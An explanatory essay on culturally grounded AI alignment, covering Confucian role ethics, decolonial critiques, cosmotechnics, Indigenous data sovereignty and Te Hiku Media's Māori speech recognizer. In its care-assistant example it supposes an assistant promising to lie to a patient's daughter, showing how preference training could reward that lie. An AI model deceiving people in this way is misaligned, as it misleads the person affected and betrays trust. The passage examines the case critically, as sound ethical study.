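AI guidelines can shift from rules to character without changing the underlying technology. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude consisted of short instructions for choosing between answers, drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current one favours wisdom, virtue and good judgment over rigid rules. Although this is closer to how Confucians describe moral life, Claude is still a language model.

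The independent researcher Wei claims in a self-published paper that models have absorbed something like *liangzhi*, the innate moral knowledge described by the Ming philosopher Wang Yangming, and that current alignment overwrites it with rules. But Wang held that people have this knowledge before any instruction, whereas a model learns everything from training.

### A mother's secret

Suppose the mother of the woman with the job offer uses a care assistant that manages her medicines and answers her daughter's messages. The mother learns she has heart failure and asks the assistant to hide it, because her daughter would turn down the job if she knew.

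In ordinary preference training, raters would compare replies to the mother. If 70 out of 100 preferred one that promised to tell the daughter all is well, the trained assistant would make that promise nearly every time. The daughter isn't in the conversation, so her interests would count only if raters happened to think of them. Engineers could add her preferences, but the answer would then depend on whose wish was stronger, and her being the patient's daughter would have no weight of its own.

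A role-based assistant would start with its role, which under Liu's first rule is to look after the mother, not to carry messages for the family. It would therefore not reveal the illness unprompted. It should be trustworthy to both women, so it would have a reason not to invent good news, and if the daughter asked, it could tell her to speak to her mother. Since Confucian loyalty includes offering counsel, it would also tell the mother that secrecy takes away her daughter's chance to act as a daughter, and offer to help her break the news.

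The texts don't require this answer. In the *Analects*, a father and son cover up for each other after a theft, and Confucius calls this upright. One could extend the permission to a mother's illness, though it applies to relatives and arguably not to a hired assistant. A nurse who had never read Confucius might also give the role-based answer, out of respect for medical confidentiality.

Current models seem to need help taking relationships into account. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) evaluated 22 models and found that many gave family and other bonds less weight than human judges did. In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), Llama 3.1 considered a lie to an elderly mother about her husband's death. It weighed truth against comfort but didn't discuss what a child, as opposed to a stranger, owes her.

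Written instructions can change a model's ethical answers without retraining. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models medical dilemmas with different ethical guidelines in their instructions, and had the other models score each answer from 0 to 2. Guidelines based on World Health Organization advice raised one model's justice score from 1.36 to 1.70, but lowered Llama 3's overall score from 1.57 to 1.25. Confucian guidelines would face a further difficulty, because none of the 12 scoring criteria mentions family duties and three reward respect for individual choice.

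### What would have to change inside the system?

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that preference training can't represent relational duties at all, because they arise over the course of a relationship and a rater sees only a pair of answers. This is too strong, since raters could compare records of whole months. But it identifies a real gap, and *Bounded Morality* (2026) has a formula that could help fill it. The paper wrote it for care ethics, a Western approach that also starts from particular relationships:

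T = Σₜ γᵗ Σ₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ ψᵤᵥ(sᵤ(t), sᵥ(t))

Here sᵤ(t) is the situation of person u at time t, ψᵤᵥ scores the state of the relationship between u and v, and γ discounts later times. The inner sum runs over relationships near the person in question.

This example uses invented scores and a γ of 0.9. If the assistant promises to lie, its relationship with the mother scores 3 now. When the daughter finds out, her relationships with her mother and the assistant score −4 and −3, so the total is 3 + 0.9 × (−7) = −3.3. If the assistant refuses to lie and advises openness, the mother is less pleased, and its relationship with her scores 1 now. Once she has told her daughter, the other two relationships score 2 and 1, so the total is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. A rater who saw only the first exchange would compare 3 with 1 and choose the lie.

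Training a model to maximize such a score would change its learning target, and the assistant would also need to remember who each person is. An ordinary transformer with stored notes could probably do both. The table compares the proposals by the levels of difference.

| Proposal | What it changes | Level of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rules based on Confucian virtues | Instructions and a preference scale | Outputs and values |
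| Tuning on Chinese rules of thumb | Training examples | Data and language |
| Alignment to the norms of a role | The standard that raters apply | Outputs and values, and perhaps the learning target |
| Scoring relationships over time | The quantity that training maximizes | Learning method |
| Reasoning from roles in robots | The program that selects and explains refusals | Learning method, including part of the design |
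| Protecting people's moral practice | Which tasks people give to machines | Ownership and purpose |

None of these proposals gives a reason to use different chips, so all of them fail the strict reading. The lenient reading depends on what would change if the makers gave up Confucianism. The relational score would stay the same, because care ethics leads to the same formula. Wong's question depends more on Confucianism, since a company with no interest in ritual would have little reason to leave the visits to the daughter.

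### Hierarchy and official harmony

Critics object that traditional Confucian roles are unequal, with sons below fathers and wives below husbands, and that a machine trained on them might teach obedience. Defenders can quote Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, whose advice appears in *Why China Succeeds* (2026): "Follow the Dao rather than the ruler; follow righteousness rather than one's father." The roles are also reciprocal, and Liu cites Confucius telling a duke that rulers must treat ministers with ritual propriety. These passages show that Confucianism doesn't require blind obedience, but for centuries families used it to demand obedience from daughters-in-law. Another problem is that the company that sells a care assistant defines its role, so the assistant, unlike a minister who could resign in protest, can object only if the company allows it to.

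Governments can also use the language of harmony for their own ends. After China's leaders made the "harmonious society" an official goal in the 2000s, internet users joked that censors had "harmonized" deleted posts. Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, writes that the officially Marxist state increasingly seeks legitimacy from the Confucian tradition, though he regards both Marxism and Confucianism as rich resources for thinking about AI. *Confucianism in International Relations* also says that the Confucian revival has given the Party cultural legitimacy, and that wartime use discredited Confucianism as a political framework in Japan.

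Li's distinction between harmony and sameness gives a good reply in theory, because deleting dissent produces sameness. It also suggests checking whether a laboratory that says it trains for harmony has a model that will explain a view the authorities dislike. But the distinction can't stop a government from using "harmony" in its own sense.

### Ubuntu and Daoist proposals

Ubuntu, a southern African ethic, holds that a person is a person through other people. Sabelo Mhlambi argued in 2020 that AI inherited a Western picture of the person as a rational individual, and he proposed Ubuntu as a basis for governing it. Like role ethics, his proposal starts from relationships, but it is more about membership in a community than about specific roles, and its requirements apply mainly to institutions. Kush Varshney finds support for particular duties in Hindu ethics.

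Some Daoist proposals would have machines do less. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses when systems should prefer minimal, reversible actions in the spirit of *wu-wei*, or effortless action. Engineers could reward such actions directly, but AI safety researchers already study penalties for large side effects without reference to Daoism.

In *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism*, Zhu, Mah and Cho (2026) interviewed 18 Daoist priests, scholars and practitioners about how they reflect on daily life. The three themes they identified, stillness, resonance and emergence, fit badly with apps that track personal data against a goal such as 10,000 steps a day. The paper offers design suggestions rather than a new kind of model, but a company that followed them might have to give up the daily targets that bring its users back.

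## How does decolonial criticism of AI differ from cosmotechnics?

Decolonial critics of AI start from history rather than from a tradition's account of how people should live, as Confucian and Daoist proposals do. They ask why a few companies in a few rich countries decide how AI works for everyone else. Like Hui, they dislike a single technology for the whole world, but they explain what is wrong with it differently and would judge the remedies differently.

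### Power that outlasts colonial rule

Coloniality is the pattern of power and knowledge that continues after colonial rule ends. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano developed the idea, and *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) applied it to AI. The paper summarizes Quijano's account of this power as control over authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. An independent country can therefore still export raw materials to its former rulers, teach university courses in their language, and regard their science as knowledge and its own as folklore.

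Decolonial writers use "metropole" for the centre of power and "periphery" for the places it dominates. Mohamed and colleagues think that today's technology corporations resemble metropoles, with consumers and civil society at the periphery. They warn that these terms can reduce people's lives to a crude division between the West and everyone else.

"Decolonial AI" (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) describes three forms of coloniality in AI. Algorithmic oppression occurs when automated decisions keep one social group below another. Algorithmic exploitation occurs when the AI industry takes unfair advantage of people, for example by paying data labellers very little. Algorithmic dispossession occurs when rules and policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a few hands.

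Mohamed and colleagues give Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, as one example of exploitation. They report that it developed and tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. It chose these countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. Mohamed and colleagues call this ethics dumping, the export of harmful or unethical practices to places with less protection. The Kenyan election doesn't fit their account well, because it came after the 2016 US presidential election, but the objection to testing on people with weaker legal protection doesn't depend on the order of the elections.

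One could explain the same events without mentioning colonies, since any company that wants to avoid regulation will look for weak laws. Mohamed and colleagues reply that the weakness of those laws and the poverty of some data workers have a history. They also ask why the company's interference attracted international attention only after it affected Western democracies. These are good reasons for including history, but they use the concept very broadly. They also apply it to Palantir, an American company that tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval, and connect that case to medical experiments on African Americans. If unequal treatment within a single country also counts, it is hard to say what evidence would show that an inequality wasn't colonial.

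Their remedies mostly change how people make and control AI. One is reverse tutelage, in which the metropole learns from the periphery. They cite a system for scoring toxic comments, which its developers improved after affected users exposed its faults. They also want communities to help design systems and to be able to contest or reverse them. The company behind the Korean chatbot could adopt all of these remedies without changing its network design or chips.

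### Varshney's particular duties

In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), IBM researcher Kush Varshney adds moral absolutism to the list of colonial mechanisms. He argues that alignment is colonial when a powerful company treats its own ethics as valid for everyone. AI companies say they want their models to be helpful and harmless, and he asks, "Helpful to whom? Harmless to whom?" He also objects that customers can't retrain the values of a closed model, and that current methods accept values only as explicit instructions, while many societies teach morality through stories, painting, dance and ritual.

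Varshney's alternative draws on Hindu ethics, which distinguishes *sādhāraṇa-dharma*, or common duties such as telling the truth and not harming living beings, from *viśeṣa-dharma*, the duties of a particular person in a particular situation. A soldier may believe in not harming others and still kill enemies in battle, and a doctor may lie to protect a patient from shock. A care assistant that learned from the doctor's example might agree to hide a mother's heart failure from her daughter. Varshney distinguishes his approach from care ethics because the Hindu ideal treats a preference for one's own children as selfish.

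Varshney sets four requirements. Developers must be able to retune the model to their community's norms, values must come from the communities that will use it, people must be able to express those values in forms other than commandments, and the process must be affordable. He illustrates the last requirement with the story of Ekalavya, a tribal youth in the *Mahābhārata*. A royal archery teacher refuses to teach Ekalavya, who trains alone in front of a statue of the teacher and becomes the world's best archer. The teacher then demands his right thumb as payment. Varshney uses the story to argue that free access to a model is of little use to a community that can't afford to use it.

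Low-rank adaptation, the method that Czolgowski and Iyasele used on the Polish model Bielik, keeps the cost down. The weights it adds to a table W are the product of two much smaller tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. A community could train such an adapter on its own examples and put it in a public library, where others could use or revise it. A controller would choose one or more adapters for each request. Varshney suggests a contextual bandit, a program that tries different options in different situations and learns which ones get the best feedback. The controller might load an adapter for family duties when the Korean woman asked about her parents, and one for employment when she asked about her contract.

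This would change the system significantly, because values could change from one request to the next and people outside the company could write them. The base model, its learning method and its hardware would stay the same. Parts of the plan don't exist yet. The controller needs feedback on whether it chose well, but Varshney acknowledges that there are no standard tests for harms that depend on context. He also says researchers don't yet know how to extract values from a story or a dance. If engineers labelled each story with a moral to extract its values, they could cause the ontological flattening that Mushkani describes.

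Particular duties can also be oppressive, since duties that depend on social station have helped to justify caste. Varshney quotes defenders who say that Hinduism can be separated from caste today, and he condemns Hindu nationalists for using decolonial arguments to justify anti-Muslim laws and vigilantism. But Hindu nationalists could add an adapter to an open library as easily as anyone else. He also dismisses the worry that models with few controls are dangerous, partly because other researchers judged the added risk negligible. Those researchers were writing about the open models of 2023, and the argument weakens as such models become more capable.

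### Zhang and Lu on exposure to harm

In the 2026 paper *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, Zhang and Lu criticize the idea that communities have values engineers can simply collect. Categories such as "Global South users" turn divided societies into fixed preference profiles, and even well-meant efforts to include such groups can make them objects that other people describe. A well-paid technology worker and an insecurely employed content moderator in the same country may have very different relations to AI.

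They call their alternative relational pluriversal alignment. "Pluriversal" refers to a world with room for many ways of knowing. They propose three commitments. People who bear more of the harm from AI should have more say over it. Developers should consider people's position in the system, such as their working conditions and dependence on a platform, rather than their nationality or ethnicity. And people who face similar risks in different countries should act together, instead of having engineers average their preferences.

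Zhang and Lu describe decolonial criticism as a critical lens more than a blueprint, so its effect on a real system has to be inferred. Besides consulting a representative sample of 100 Koreans, the makers of the Korean chatbot would consult the workers who screen its training data for violent material, wherever they live, and people whose dialect it misunderstands. They would also give both groups some power to block a release. This is a clear answer to Kasirzadeh's question about who should have authority over values. It is less useful for the woman's question about the job abroad, because the people most exposed to harm from the chatbot may be as divided on that question as the 100 raters were.

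### Four points of disagreement

The table compares these critics with Hui.

| Question | Decolonial critics | Hui |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong? | Wealth, authority and recognized knowledge are still distributed along colonial lines | One understanding of technology has spread over the whole world |
| Who should act? | Developers, regulators and the communities that bear the harm | Every culture, by reworking its own technical thought |
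| What counts as success? | Affected people can shape, contest and reverse AI systems | Several cosmotechnics lead to different technological futures |
| What happens to existing technology? | People open it up, adapt it and share control of it | People reappropriate it within a different framework |

Suppose a coalition of African, Asian and Latin American states built its own data centres, paid data workers well and trained ordinary language models under rules that citizens could contest. Mohamed and colleagues would have reason to call this a great success, but Hui told Lovink (2017), in *Philosophy of Technology in China*, that a coalition of these regions is important but not sufficient. Unless its members also reinvent their own cosmotechnics, he said, they will change only the "geographical configuration of power" and not the nature of globalization. He considers the worldwide spread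 of one technology a form of neocolonialism in itself.

Suppose a rich company designed a system around a non-Western cosmology and refused whatever that cosmology forbade, but hired raters in Kenya for less than two dollars an hour, a wage Zhang and Lu cite from press reports. This could meet the lenient reading of technodiversity. Decolonial critics would still object to the wages and to who keeps the profits. Hui could answer that a cosmotechnics includes a morality, which ought to rule out such treatment. But Hui also says that the kind of morality varies between cultures, so his definition doesn't guarantee fair pay.

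The two projects also have different timescales. Hui expects his to take several generations and began it with a philosophical history of China. Mohamed and colleagues address people building AI systems now and point to existing groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African network of machine learning researchers.

Decolonial criticism and cosmotechnics are closest on existing technology, which neither wants to abandon. Mohamed and colleagues hope that AI can become what the historian David Edgerton calls a creole technology, an import that people adapt to local needs in original ways. Hui is more sceptical of clever uses, and told Lovink that people who organize social movements on Facebook may overlook its main purposes and functions. For him, adaptation has to extend to the ideas behind the system, which is much harder to achieve and to check.

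### Hui's complaint and the decolonial reply

Hui extends his complaint that postcolonial theory neglects technology to decolonial theory, which developed mainly among Latin American thinkers such as Quijano rather than out of literary and historical studies of empire. In *On the Persistence of the Non-modern*, he directs the complaint mainly at the philosopher Enrique Dussel, who proposed "transmodernity", a dialogue in which cultures learn from European modernity and criticize it from their own standpoints. Hui asks how such a dialogue can take place while one technological system is transforming all the participants. He accepts that Dussel paid some attention to technology but says it never became a theme of the theory. In a footnote, he thanks Walter Mignolo, a leading decolonial theorist, for confirming this.

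Hui supports the complaint with the historian Arnold Toynbee's observation that East Asian countries turned Europeans away when they brought both religion and technology, but later accepted the technology alone. On this account, a critic who fights over values and leaves out technology repeats the Chinese reformers' mistake.

The complaint may be fair to Dussel, but it doesn't fit Mohamed and colleagues, whose subject is AI. They also question whether enough data can give a complete picture of the world, which is close to Hui's concern. Hui could still say, with support from the remedies they propose, that they examine what AI does to people and who controls it but take its basic design for granted.

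A decolonial critic could reply that a theory about worldviews can leave out labour, extraction and ownership. Zhang and Lu make this argument against approaches to alignment that sort people by culture, though none of the critics discussed here directs it at Hui. They want to focus on working conditions and dependence instead of cultural identity, because exploitation divides people who share a culture and unites people who don't. Applied to Hui, the argument is that the term "Chinese cosmotechnics" could cover both the owner of an AI company and the workers who label its data without describing the relation between them.

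The reply has some force, because Hui's main concepts, Qi and Dao, concern tools and the order of the world, not wages or property. His 2023 essay on ChatGPT does mention the poorly paid workers who help to train such systems, but paying them all well would not change what he regards as the main problem.

### The Rio paper on regulation

In *Technodiversity and the global majority*, the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a non-profit, tries to combine the two approaches for policymakers. The paper dates from when the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act and Brazil was considering a bill that borrowed the European method of sorting uses of AI by risk. ITS Rio worries that countries will copy a single approach to regulation along with a single idea of technology.

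It takes its theory from Hui and its link with decolonization from Domenico Fiormonte, who calls technodiversity a key to digital decolonization. Fiormonte also thinks communities should be able to reject a technology they find invasive or harmful. The families' cooperative uses this freedom on a small scale by keeping its chatbot out of family decisions.

ITS Rio recommends that regulators and policymakers consider technodiversity when they write and apply rules for AI. It asks them to stop treating a universal superintelligence as the goal and to recognize kinds of intelligence that can't be reduced to calculation. It also recommends considering how indigenous and other non-modern knowledge could contribute to new technologies, and calls for a global alliance of governments, companies, researchers and civil society to promote these aims.

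ITS Rio's recommendations include no legal wording and don't explain how an official would recognize a technodiverse system. Their most concrete example is Hui's idea of a social network whose basic units are groups rather than individuals. Brazil could support something like this through research grants or public contracts without first deciding whether it belongs to another cosmotechnics.

The paper also shows how combining the two approaches can weaken one of them. ITS Rio says people should focus on the assumptions about knowledge behind a technology instead of on property, a concern it associates with the free software movement. But Varshney's plan depends on the openness that movement demands, because a community can't add its own adapter to a model whose owner keeps the weights private. Even a group-based social network with a different idea of community would have a similar problem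 if a foreign company owned it and could change its rules.

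## What do Indigenous and community-built AI projects do differently?

Varshney's plan depends on communities putting their values into a library that anyone can use, and many Indigenous groups have reason to be wary of that. Magabala Books, an Aboriginal publisher in Australia, began in the 1980s because outsiders were taking First Nations stories without permission or payment. Its chief executive, Lilly Brown, says in Te Ao Māori News' *Indigenous creatives facing ‘double colonisation’ at the hands of AI* (2026) that Meta scraped 37 of the publisher's titles and that no law lets the publisher stop it. Some communities have started to build their own language technology, partly to set the terms on which others use it.

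### Open data and the CARE principles

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their people, lands, languages and knowledge, whoever stores it. It goes beyond individual privacy. A genealogy or a ceremonial song concerns a whole family or tribe, so one member's consent may not be enough.

Much guidance on research data follows the FAIR principles, under which people should be able to find, access and reuse data and combine it with other data. FAIR data need not be open, because the holder can still require permission. An open licence lets anyone reuse the data, often including for profit. Neither approach requires anyone to consider who benefits or how the holder got the data.

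The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 to complement the FAIR data principles. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* lists them as collective benefit (Indigenous peoples should gain from the data), authority to control (others must respect their right to decide about it), responsibility (people who use the data must share how it supports Indigenous self-determination) and ethics (Indigenous rights and wellbeing come first at every stage).

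Suppose a university holds a recording of an elder telling a family story. Under an open licence, a company could train a voice assistant on it and sell the assistant to the elder's grandchildren. If the university followed the CARE principles, it could still list the recording in its catalogue, but the elder's people would decide whether anyone could train AI on it.

The principles have no legal force, and they don't settle who speaks for a people. A Māori specification that Karaitiana Taiuru presented in November 2026 is much more specific. Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026) reports that it contains 80 mandatory design requirements and sorts Māori data into three classes. Developers may use *noa* data freely, must consult the data's guardians before using *tapu* data, and must keep *rāhui* data offline because it is too sacred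 for any AI system. A community can also withdraw its data from a system that proves biased, though complete withdrawal would be hard because deleting recordings doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on them.

### Te Hiku Media's recordings

Te Hiku Media is a radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, that belongs to five Māori tribes, or iwi. It has recorded its broadcasts since 1990, including interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori, a language the government had long tried to replace with English. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024), one of the station's own papers, reports that about 71,000 people, or 1.5% of the population, now speak Māori fluently.

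In 2013 the elders agreed that the recordings should go online. The station avoided the popular global platforms, whose terms require users to sign over some of their rights, and built its own. Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, on Nvidia's blog, that about 20 Māori stations now use it. The platform has about 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers, some of them born in the late 19th century.

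Transcribing all this by hand took too long, so in 2016 Te Hiku began building a speech recognizer. Part of the money came from a claim under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. Keoni Mahelona, the station's Native Hawaiian chief technology officer, writes in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022) that the claim was over the 4G radio spectrum.

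A speech recognizer learns from recordings paired with exact transcripts. Te Hiku first invited elders to the station to read phrases aloud, which won their support but produced too little speech. It then ran a public campaign, Kōrero Māori, in which more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days. This produced more than 300 hours of speech, an average of about seven minutes per person.

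### The speech recognizer and its accuracy

Te Hiku trained its first model on nearly 400 hours of labelled speech, using Mozilla's open DeepSpeech design. The later models use Nvidia's version of the Conformer, a transformer with added steps that pick out patterns in neighbouring sounds. Many speakers switch between Māori and English, so Te Hiku trained a bilingual model from scratch on its own data. That model has 120 million weights, compared with 1,550 million in the largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. Te Hiku's hardware is eight Nvidia A100 chips in what Mahelona calls a "derelict, rundown, musky-smelling building".

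The usual measure of a recognizer is its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words and N the number of words in the correct transcript. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data grew to about 5,000 hours and the error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The Nvidia blog gives an accuracy of 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes the two languages.

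Outsiders can't easily check these figures, because Te Hiku keeps its test recordings private to protect the community's control over them. The model did worse on FLEURS, a public test, as it got better at recognizing native speakers. Duncan and colleagues blame the test, with good reason. Its Māori part has only four speakers, two of whom pronounce the language poorly. All four read Wikipedia sentences translated from English. In one, the translator described heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight. Te Hiku's own test has 37 speakers, including people born before 1930 who learned Māori at home with little influence from English. Users still have to trust Te Hiku's results, though, because it wrote the test and doesn't publish it.

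Te Hiku also has an unusual way of deciding when a model is ready. Leoni and colleagues describe a new version that had a lower error rate because it no longer dropped words when the speaker changed. But the station's language specialists noticed a new problem. People in the far north often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakamua* ("forward") sounds like *hakamua*, and the model had started writing it as *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The error-rate formula counts this as two errors, one wrong word and one added word, which is too few to affect the average much.

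The team held the model back. It suspected that 930 hours of extra English had taught the model to write every *h* sound as *h*, so it added about 90 hours of regional speech and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages, which solved the problem. The new version had also started to confuse *ko* and *kua*, but the team would have released it anyway, because either word could be grammatical. A laboratory that judged models only by the average would have released the version that garbled the local dialect.

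### Guardianship and the objection to Whisper

Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga ("guardianship") License allows the station to use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori. Under the version for Kaituhi, its transcription service, the person or group that submits a recording remains its guardian and decides, according to Māori custom (*tikanga*), whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the software. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that the license also covers Te Hiku's partnerships with outside organizations.

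Te Hiku accepts similar conditions when it borrows recordings. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) describes the first time New Zealand's public radio broadcaster opened its archive for use in building AI tools. Te Hiku receives only unrestricted material that RNZ has already broadcast, and it may not profit from the recordings or reuse them in ways the parties haven't agreed on. The parties will also review whether the tools get better at handling dialects and names no longer in use.

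OpenAI, by contrast, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web and released it in September 2022 for anyone to download. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori, more than three times what Te Hiku had for its first model. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, asking where the Indigenous data came from and, in a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, "who gave them the right to create a derived work".

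Mahelona and colleagues object that OpenAI may have given away something that wasn't its to give when it shared its Whisper model, though supporters of open data would normally praise such sharing. According to a summary on the website Best of AI, Te Hiku fine-tuned Whisper on its own data and greatly reduced the errors, but still refused to deploy it. If the summary is right, Te Hiku gave up a convenient model because of where Whisper's training data came from.

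Māori disagree about whether guardianship solves the problem. Taiuru argues in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?* that automatic recognition and translation of Māori are colonisation no matter who builds them, and that traditional stories contain warnings against recording the voice. He also led the work on the 80 requirements, so he presumably accepts some AI systems under strict conditions.

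By 2026, other groups were also using the idea of guardianship. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026) describes a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, based on about 2,200 sentences read by one woman. The project's supervisor, Te Taka Keegan, calls it "sovereign AI", although an unsolicited award from Google helped pay for it. According to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026), Keegan is not releasing the voice publicly and is discussing with three tribes how they could become its guardians.

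Google has also adopted some of the vocabulary. In July, Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026) reported that the Māori Language Commission would be guardian of the word list behind a new voice for place names. Google still owns the voice model and the app.

### Masakhane's open approach

Masakhane is a network of African researchers that began in 2019, and its name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu. Like Te Hiku, it wants speakers of a language to build the tools for it, but it shares most of its work openly. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, a 2020 paper by Wilhelmina Nekoto and many co-authors, presented translation models for more than 30 African languages, with human evaluations for about a third of them. The contributors, some of whom had no formal training in the field, trained ordinary transformers,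 largely on Google's free cloud service, and published their data, code and models. In 2021, Masakhane members released MasakhaNER, a set of news texts in ten languages in which speakers had marked dates and the names of people, places and organizations.

Openness makes sense for Masakhane because speakers of Luo or Wolof have suffered at least as much from neglect as from extraction. A shared dataset lets a student in one country build on work from another, and no single station or tribe could cover so many languages. But much of Masakhane's early training text came from JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses publications whose owner had not agreed to this use. Companies can also use Masakhane's open datasets to improve their own products without giving anything back. CARE allows openness only if the community chooses it.

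### Starting from different concepts

Te Hiku and Masakhane mostly accept the existing design of AI systems. Lewis, Abdilla and colleagues (2020) question that design in *Indigenous protocol and artificial intelligence position paper*. Davidson (2020) reports that the paper came out of 20 months of discussion and two workshops with people from Indigenous communities in New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. Mahelona co-wrote it. "Protocol" here means guidelines for starting, maintaining and developing relationships, not the computing sense of rules for exchanging data. The University of Oregon's *Indigenous Protocol and AI* notes that these include relationships with animals and with things that others assume to be inanimate. It adds that the paper avoids merging many peoples into one Indigenous view.

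According to the paper's guidelines, all computational technology reflects a culture, a view close to Hui's. The guidelines also call for developers to consider ethics at every step, from mining the minerals to writing the software. One contribution, led by the Lakota artist Suzanne Kite, models the making of a computing device on the steps for building a sweat lodge, beginning with the device's stones and metals. Few AI proposals address hardware, and fewer do so because of a cosmology. This one is still a proposal, with no working chip, and the group's prototype, an app that names the objects in a photograph in Hawaiian, used ordinary image recognition.

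Abundant Intelligences continues this work with a Canadian grant of more than $22 million. Its founders argue that AI's biases come partly from Western rationalist ideas of knowledge, which they consider too narrow a basis for defining intelligence. The MacArthur Foundation's *Concordia University* says that the programme will adapt existing methods to Indigenous knowledge systems and develop new computational practices from within Indigenous contexts. The programme's page lists 48 researchers at 13 universities or institutes and eight community organizations. The six-year plan is to integrate existing AI, then imagine alternatives, and work on new forms of intelligence in years five and six. It is therefore too early to say whether different starting concepts will lead to a different learning method.

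### Shared tools and different owners

The last column of the table combines the position paper with Abundant Intelligences, and most of it describes aims.

| Level | Te Hiku Media | Masakhane | Protocol paper and Abundant Intelligences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs and values | The sound of native speakers, with language specialists deciding on release | Usable tools for neglected languages | Good relationships, including with non-humans |
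| Data and language | The station's archive and volunteers' recordings | Existing texts, plus speakers' own translations and labels | Knowledge that communities hold |
| Learning method | Standard | Standard | Standard so far, with new methods as an aim |
| Hardware and suppliers | Nvidia chips on its own premises | Often Google's cloud | Ethical rules for materials and manufacture |
| Ownership and purpose | Five tribes, for the benefit of Māori | A research network, with results open to anyone | Communities and universities together |

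None of these projects is yet an example of technodiversity in the strict sense. Te Hiku designed its own tests and release rules, but any laboratory could run the same Conformer on the same chips.

Te Hiku fits the lenient reading better than any of the state-led models. If its staff had not held to the idea of guardianship, the archive might be on YouTube, the licence might be an ordinary open one, and the station could have used Whisper. Te Hiku also knowingly accepted slightly worse results for younger and bilingual speakers to improve its recognition of native speakers. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, an article named after the station, describes Māori self-determination as a way of life guided by *tikanga*, not a set of rules.

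History probably explains much of Te Hiku's caution, since any minority that had lost its land and nearly lost its language might guard its recordings, whatever it believed about the cosmos. Such beliefs aren't needed to explain the decision about *haka mua* either, because a Basque station might do the same for its own dialect. The *rāhui* class is harder to explain without reference to those beliefs. A secular archive keeps some recordings closed to protect people's privacy or its own income, but it has no category for knowledge too sacred for a machine to learn from.

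Te Hiku has its own model weights, open-source software and chips in its own building, so for now it could also keep using its borrowed tools if a supplier objected, as the lenient reading requires. The Waikato voice is less secure because a Wellington company donated its hosting and computing power for one year.

### Can this control survive competition?

A small organization can afford to build a speech recognizer, but it still needs funding. Mahelona's 2022 slides put Te Hiku's funding at $15 million. The largest project, Papa Reo, has seven years of state funding that began in 2020, so the money is now close to running out. *Teaching the machines to speak*, in Indigenous Business Review, describes Papa Reo's aim as letting smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools and keep control of their data. If the money ends before they can do so, those communities may have to choose between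 a large company's recognizer and none.

Guardianship can help a project compete. RNZ said that Te Hiku's stance on data sovereignty fitted RNZ's own values, and elders read phrases for a station they knew. Peter-Lucas Jones, who heads Te Hiku, told RNZ that its tools recognize spoken Māori better than those of the big technology companies, which he credits to good data, relationships and expertise. But his figures are from 2024, and large companies now have more reason to care about the language. Users who only want subtitles may choose whichever tool is free and already on their phone.

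The licence can't prevent this because it binds only people who get recordings from Te Hiku, and OpenAI found 1,381 hours elsewhere. Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes, who has written a book on Indigenous AI governance, fears that large companies' models will merge the dialects of different tribes into one standard Māori. In Te Ao Māori News' *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa’s first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026), she says Māori should build their own systems. Storage may be easier to defend than models. Te Ao Māori News' *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty* (2026) describes a network in which only the group that submitted the data has the keys to decrypt it, which protects recordings that nobody has yet put online.

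Language models are harder to build because they need far more data. At 150 words a minute, Te Hiku's 5,000 hours of training speech would contain about 45 million words, while the Swiss team trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens. A University of Waikato report on building a Māori language model discusses low-rank adaptation, the low-compute method Varshney recommends. A Māori chatbot would therefore probably start from another developer's weights, as the Korean one did. Its guardians could keep their own archive out of it, but they couldn't remove the Māori text that the original developer had already used.

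## Would many different AI systems make catastrophe less or more likely?

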